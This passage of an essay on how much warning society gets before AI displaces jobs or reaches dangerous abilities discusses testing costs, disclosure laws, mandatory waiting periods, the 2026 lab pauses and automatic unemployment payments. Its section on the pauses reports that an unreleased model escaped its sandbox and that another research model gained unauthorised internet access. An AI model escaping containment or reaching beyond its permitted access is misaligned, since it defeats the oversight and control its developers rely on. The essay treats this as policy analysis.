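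Repeated trials would show employers how dependable an agent is, and show governments whether it ever succeeds at an attack. Both take many more runs than testers usually do. If an agent succeeds 299 times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. A tester also needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an agent that succeeds 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed at least $50 a run on AISI's hardest range. At $50 each, 299 runs of a single scenario would cost about $15,000. METR runs each task six times, and AISI has reported results from ten attempts. Kelly and colleagues publish consistency scores, but only for very short tasks. Even 300 runs of one task would reveal little about another, because agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others.

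None of these tests covers people and AI working together. Tracking the human minutes still needed for each finished project would show AI replacing human work before it can do the last remaining task. Suppose a report takes 600 minutes to write without AI, and the human time halves every year. After three years it takes 75 minutes, so one person can do the work of eight, yet AI could have scored zero throughout on a test that allowed no human help. OpenAI has published how often people intervene in its agents' work, but not how long they spend on it. To measure this, employers would have to ask staff to log the time they spend on instructions, checks and corrections, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. The minutes also fall when people stop checking carefully, so employers would need to measure quality too.

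A count of the jobs for which AI lacks only one ability would come closest to measuring how many could switch together. No organisation seems to publish one. In the earlier example of an economy with a hundred occupations, where AI cannot notice its own mistakes until 2033, the count would rise by ten a year and reach sixty just before all sixty switched. Employment would not have changed during those six years. The count could not predict when the jobs would switch, since nobody would know when AI was going to learn the skill, but a government could use it to judge how large a shock to plan for.

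Such a count would be expensive because it would need a test for every requirement of hundreds of occupations. It would also depend on how testers divide jobs into tasks, since the job of Kremer's waiter could be counted as one task or three. And employers sometimes dismiss workers before a machine can do the whole job, as landlords did with cotton tenants a decade before the picking machine came. Testers could make the same count for harmful projects, but publishing it would show attackers which ability to concentrate on, so a government might have to keep it secret.

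### What employers and AI companies could disclose

Hiring gives earlier notice than employment. If people stay in an occupation for 20 years on average, employers replace about 5% of them each year, so halving hiring lowers employment by only 2.5% in the first year. Researchers can get data on young workers and junior hiring, as in the Stanford and Harvard studies, but the data come from private firms that chose to share or advertise them. Hiring also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the rise in American interest rates in 2022.

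Governments could require employers to report job losses that AI has caused. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill under which large companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to hire because of AI. Counting unfilled posts is sensible because the firms in the Harvard study cut junior staff mostly by hiring fewer of them.

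Any such law relies on the employer to name the cause, which is a weakness. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and in the following months no employer answered yes. A company might deny that AI was responsible to avoid bad publicity, or claim that it was to impress investors. A count of jobs and hires by occupation would be harder to distort, and researchers could look for the cause themselves.

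Quarterly reports might also be too slow. If they are due a month after the quarter ends, a layoff on the first day of a quarter could take four months to appear. In the earlier economy whose switching points are close together, the share of jobs switched rises from a tenth to half in slightly under four months.

AI companies have begun to disclose more about their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Figures on computing power could help show whether AI or extra experiments explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, if they separate experiments from training runs and go back to 2025. AI's share of the research is harder to interpret, because agents can work most of the hours while people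 still make the important decisions.

Outsiders also need to learn of results sooner than METR's readers did, 113 days after the date of the models it had reviewed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He has since said that the first evaluators have started work. Evaluators inside the company will notice a change earlier, but the public may not hear about it any sooner. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to remove details that could speed up other developers, and the same reason will apply to what the next evaluators find.

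Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies could set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

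Companies already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. An obvious one is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, so both started from the same loss, but R1 could do far longer sums.

### Lengthening the warning

The easiest way to lengthen the warning is to set the alert level lower. As calculated earlier, each halving of the level adds one doubling time of notice, or about four months at METR's pace. But a very low level sets off expensive preparations years too early, and no level gives notice if people cannot agree on when a model reached it. Such disagreement is already a problem for Anthropic's thresholds on automated research. Cotra reports that the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet"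 the danger threshold for accelerated progress, but Cotra thinks it had already crossed that threshold.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects such disputes to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research. A regulator could enforce a cap by counting processors, without having to recognise a dangerous ability. But a fixed cap would weaken over time because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same compute.

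A compulsory wait before anyone uses a new model gives some notice even if every test misses the danger. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, and use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company could keep training in the meantime, because banning that would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would apply once a version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by improving in many small steps, though somebody would still have to judge what counts as "substantially" more capable.

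In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with a similar rule. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment.

### What the pauses of 2026 bought

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was working on securing its research systems, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

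About a month later, another research model gained limited internet access, so the August work had evidently not fixed containment. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs frontier training without live internet access.

Anthropic also changed its pace temporarily around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

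Anthropic's longest delay came in November, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

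The AI Futures Project's modelling nevertheless suggests that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because pretraining was not the bottleneck and research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improved methods. The delay helps Anthropic's response much more than it extends the world's warning time, because Anthropic's security staff still get the full six weeks to prepare before there are any weights to steal.

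Waiting periods do better in the same model, which Gould and Bostock ran separately for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The superintelligence estimates in the table are from Gould and Bostock, and the others are from Lifland.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
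|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed by more than one wait because each generation of models helps build the next. The delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half that.

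All these figures come from one model with wide uncertainty, so the agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait is much shorter than that, and shorter than the 161 days that the developer in the first example needed to respond. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

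Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a different reason to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as wanting "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Whether a pause provides that time depends on whether open-weight developers, who are behind, learn from the leaders' models. If they do, a six-week pause by the leaders delays them too. If they progress independently, their model arrives on the same day as before, and defenders have six weeks less to prepare with the leaders' closed model.

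### Preparing before the alarm

Developers can prepare without slowing down or getting competitors to agree. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends that they decide in advance which safeguards a given ability would require, and hold a model back if those safeguards are not ready. For example, a model might be able to guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

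Preparing a response in advance can add months of usable warning time. Suppose the developer in the first worked example had already made its decision and built its safeguards, so that it needed only three weeks to confirm the test result and one week to switch the safeguards on. Its response would take 28 days instead of 161, and its usable warning time would rise from 23 days to 156. OpenAI has a central system that can act even faster, stopping a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though a person must first decide to give the order.

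A company can also rewrite its promise once keeping it becomes expensive, and Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause in February 2026. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, which would take that choice away from the company. Neither a promise nor such a law helps if the company underestimates what its model can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

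Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) focuses on the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Governments cannot keep an ability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls, so Toner wants them to use the buffer to strengthen defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. If criminals use AI to imitate voices on the phone, the police can deter some of them, banks can call customers back before moving money, and insurers can compensate the victims.

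For hacking, the buffer has recently been about four to seven months, but it does not protect anyone from the first model that has the ability. The Hugging Face breach happened before OpenAI had released its model to any customers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and recommend defences that do not rely on AI forecasts. A hospital that can restore its computers from backups is better off whether AI improves quickly or slowly. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for highly consequential work, partly because regulators insist on safety. The AI Futures Project disputes this in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, citing an untested update released by one of the world's most influential websites.

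Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about most organisations. If they are, cautious hospitals would keep their staff for longer, but a single careless company could still cause a disaster. Resilience also costs money, and a government that can afford better ventilation or better software security, but not both, needs some forecast to choose between them.

### Payments that start by themselves

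A warning does workers little good if help arrives a year after their wages stop. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money once the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. Congress would set the terms beforehand, and nobody would have to prove that AI or anything else had caused the rise.

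If unemployment climbed by half a point a month, the payments would start within three months. If it climbed by 0.04 points a month, the yearly rise of 0.48 points would never be large enough to trigger them, even though the rate would be nearly five points higher after ten years. The official rate also leaves out young people who give up looking for a first job, and the first signs of replacement have been in entry-level hiring.

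The trigger can also go off by mistake, as it did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. And after a single large jump in unemployment, a rule with no other condition would end the payments while the people AI had replaced were still out of work. Within about a year, the new, higher rate would be the lowest of the previous year, so the rule would no longer detect a rise.
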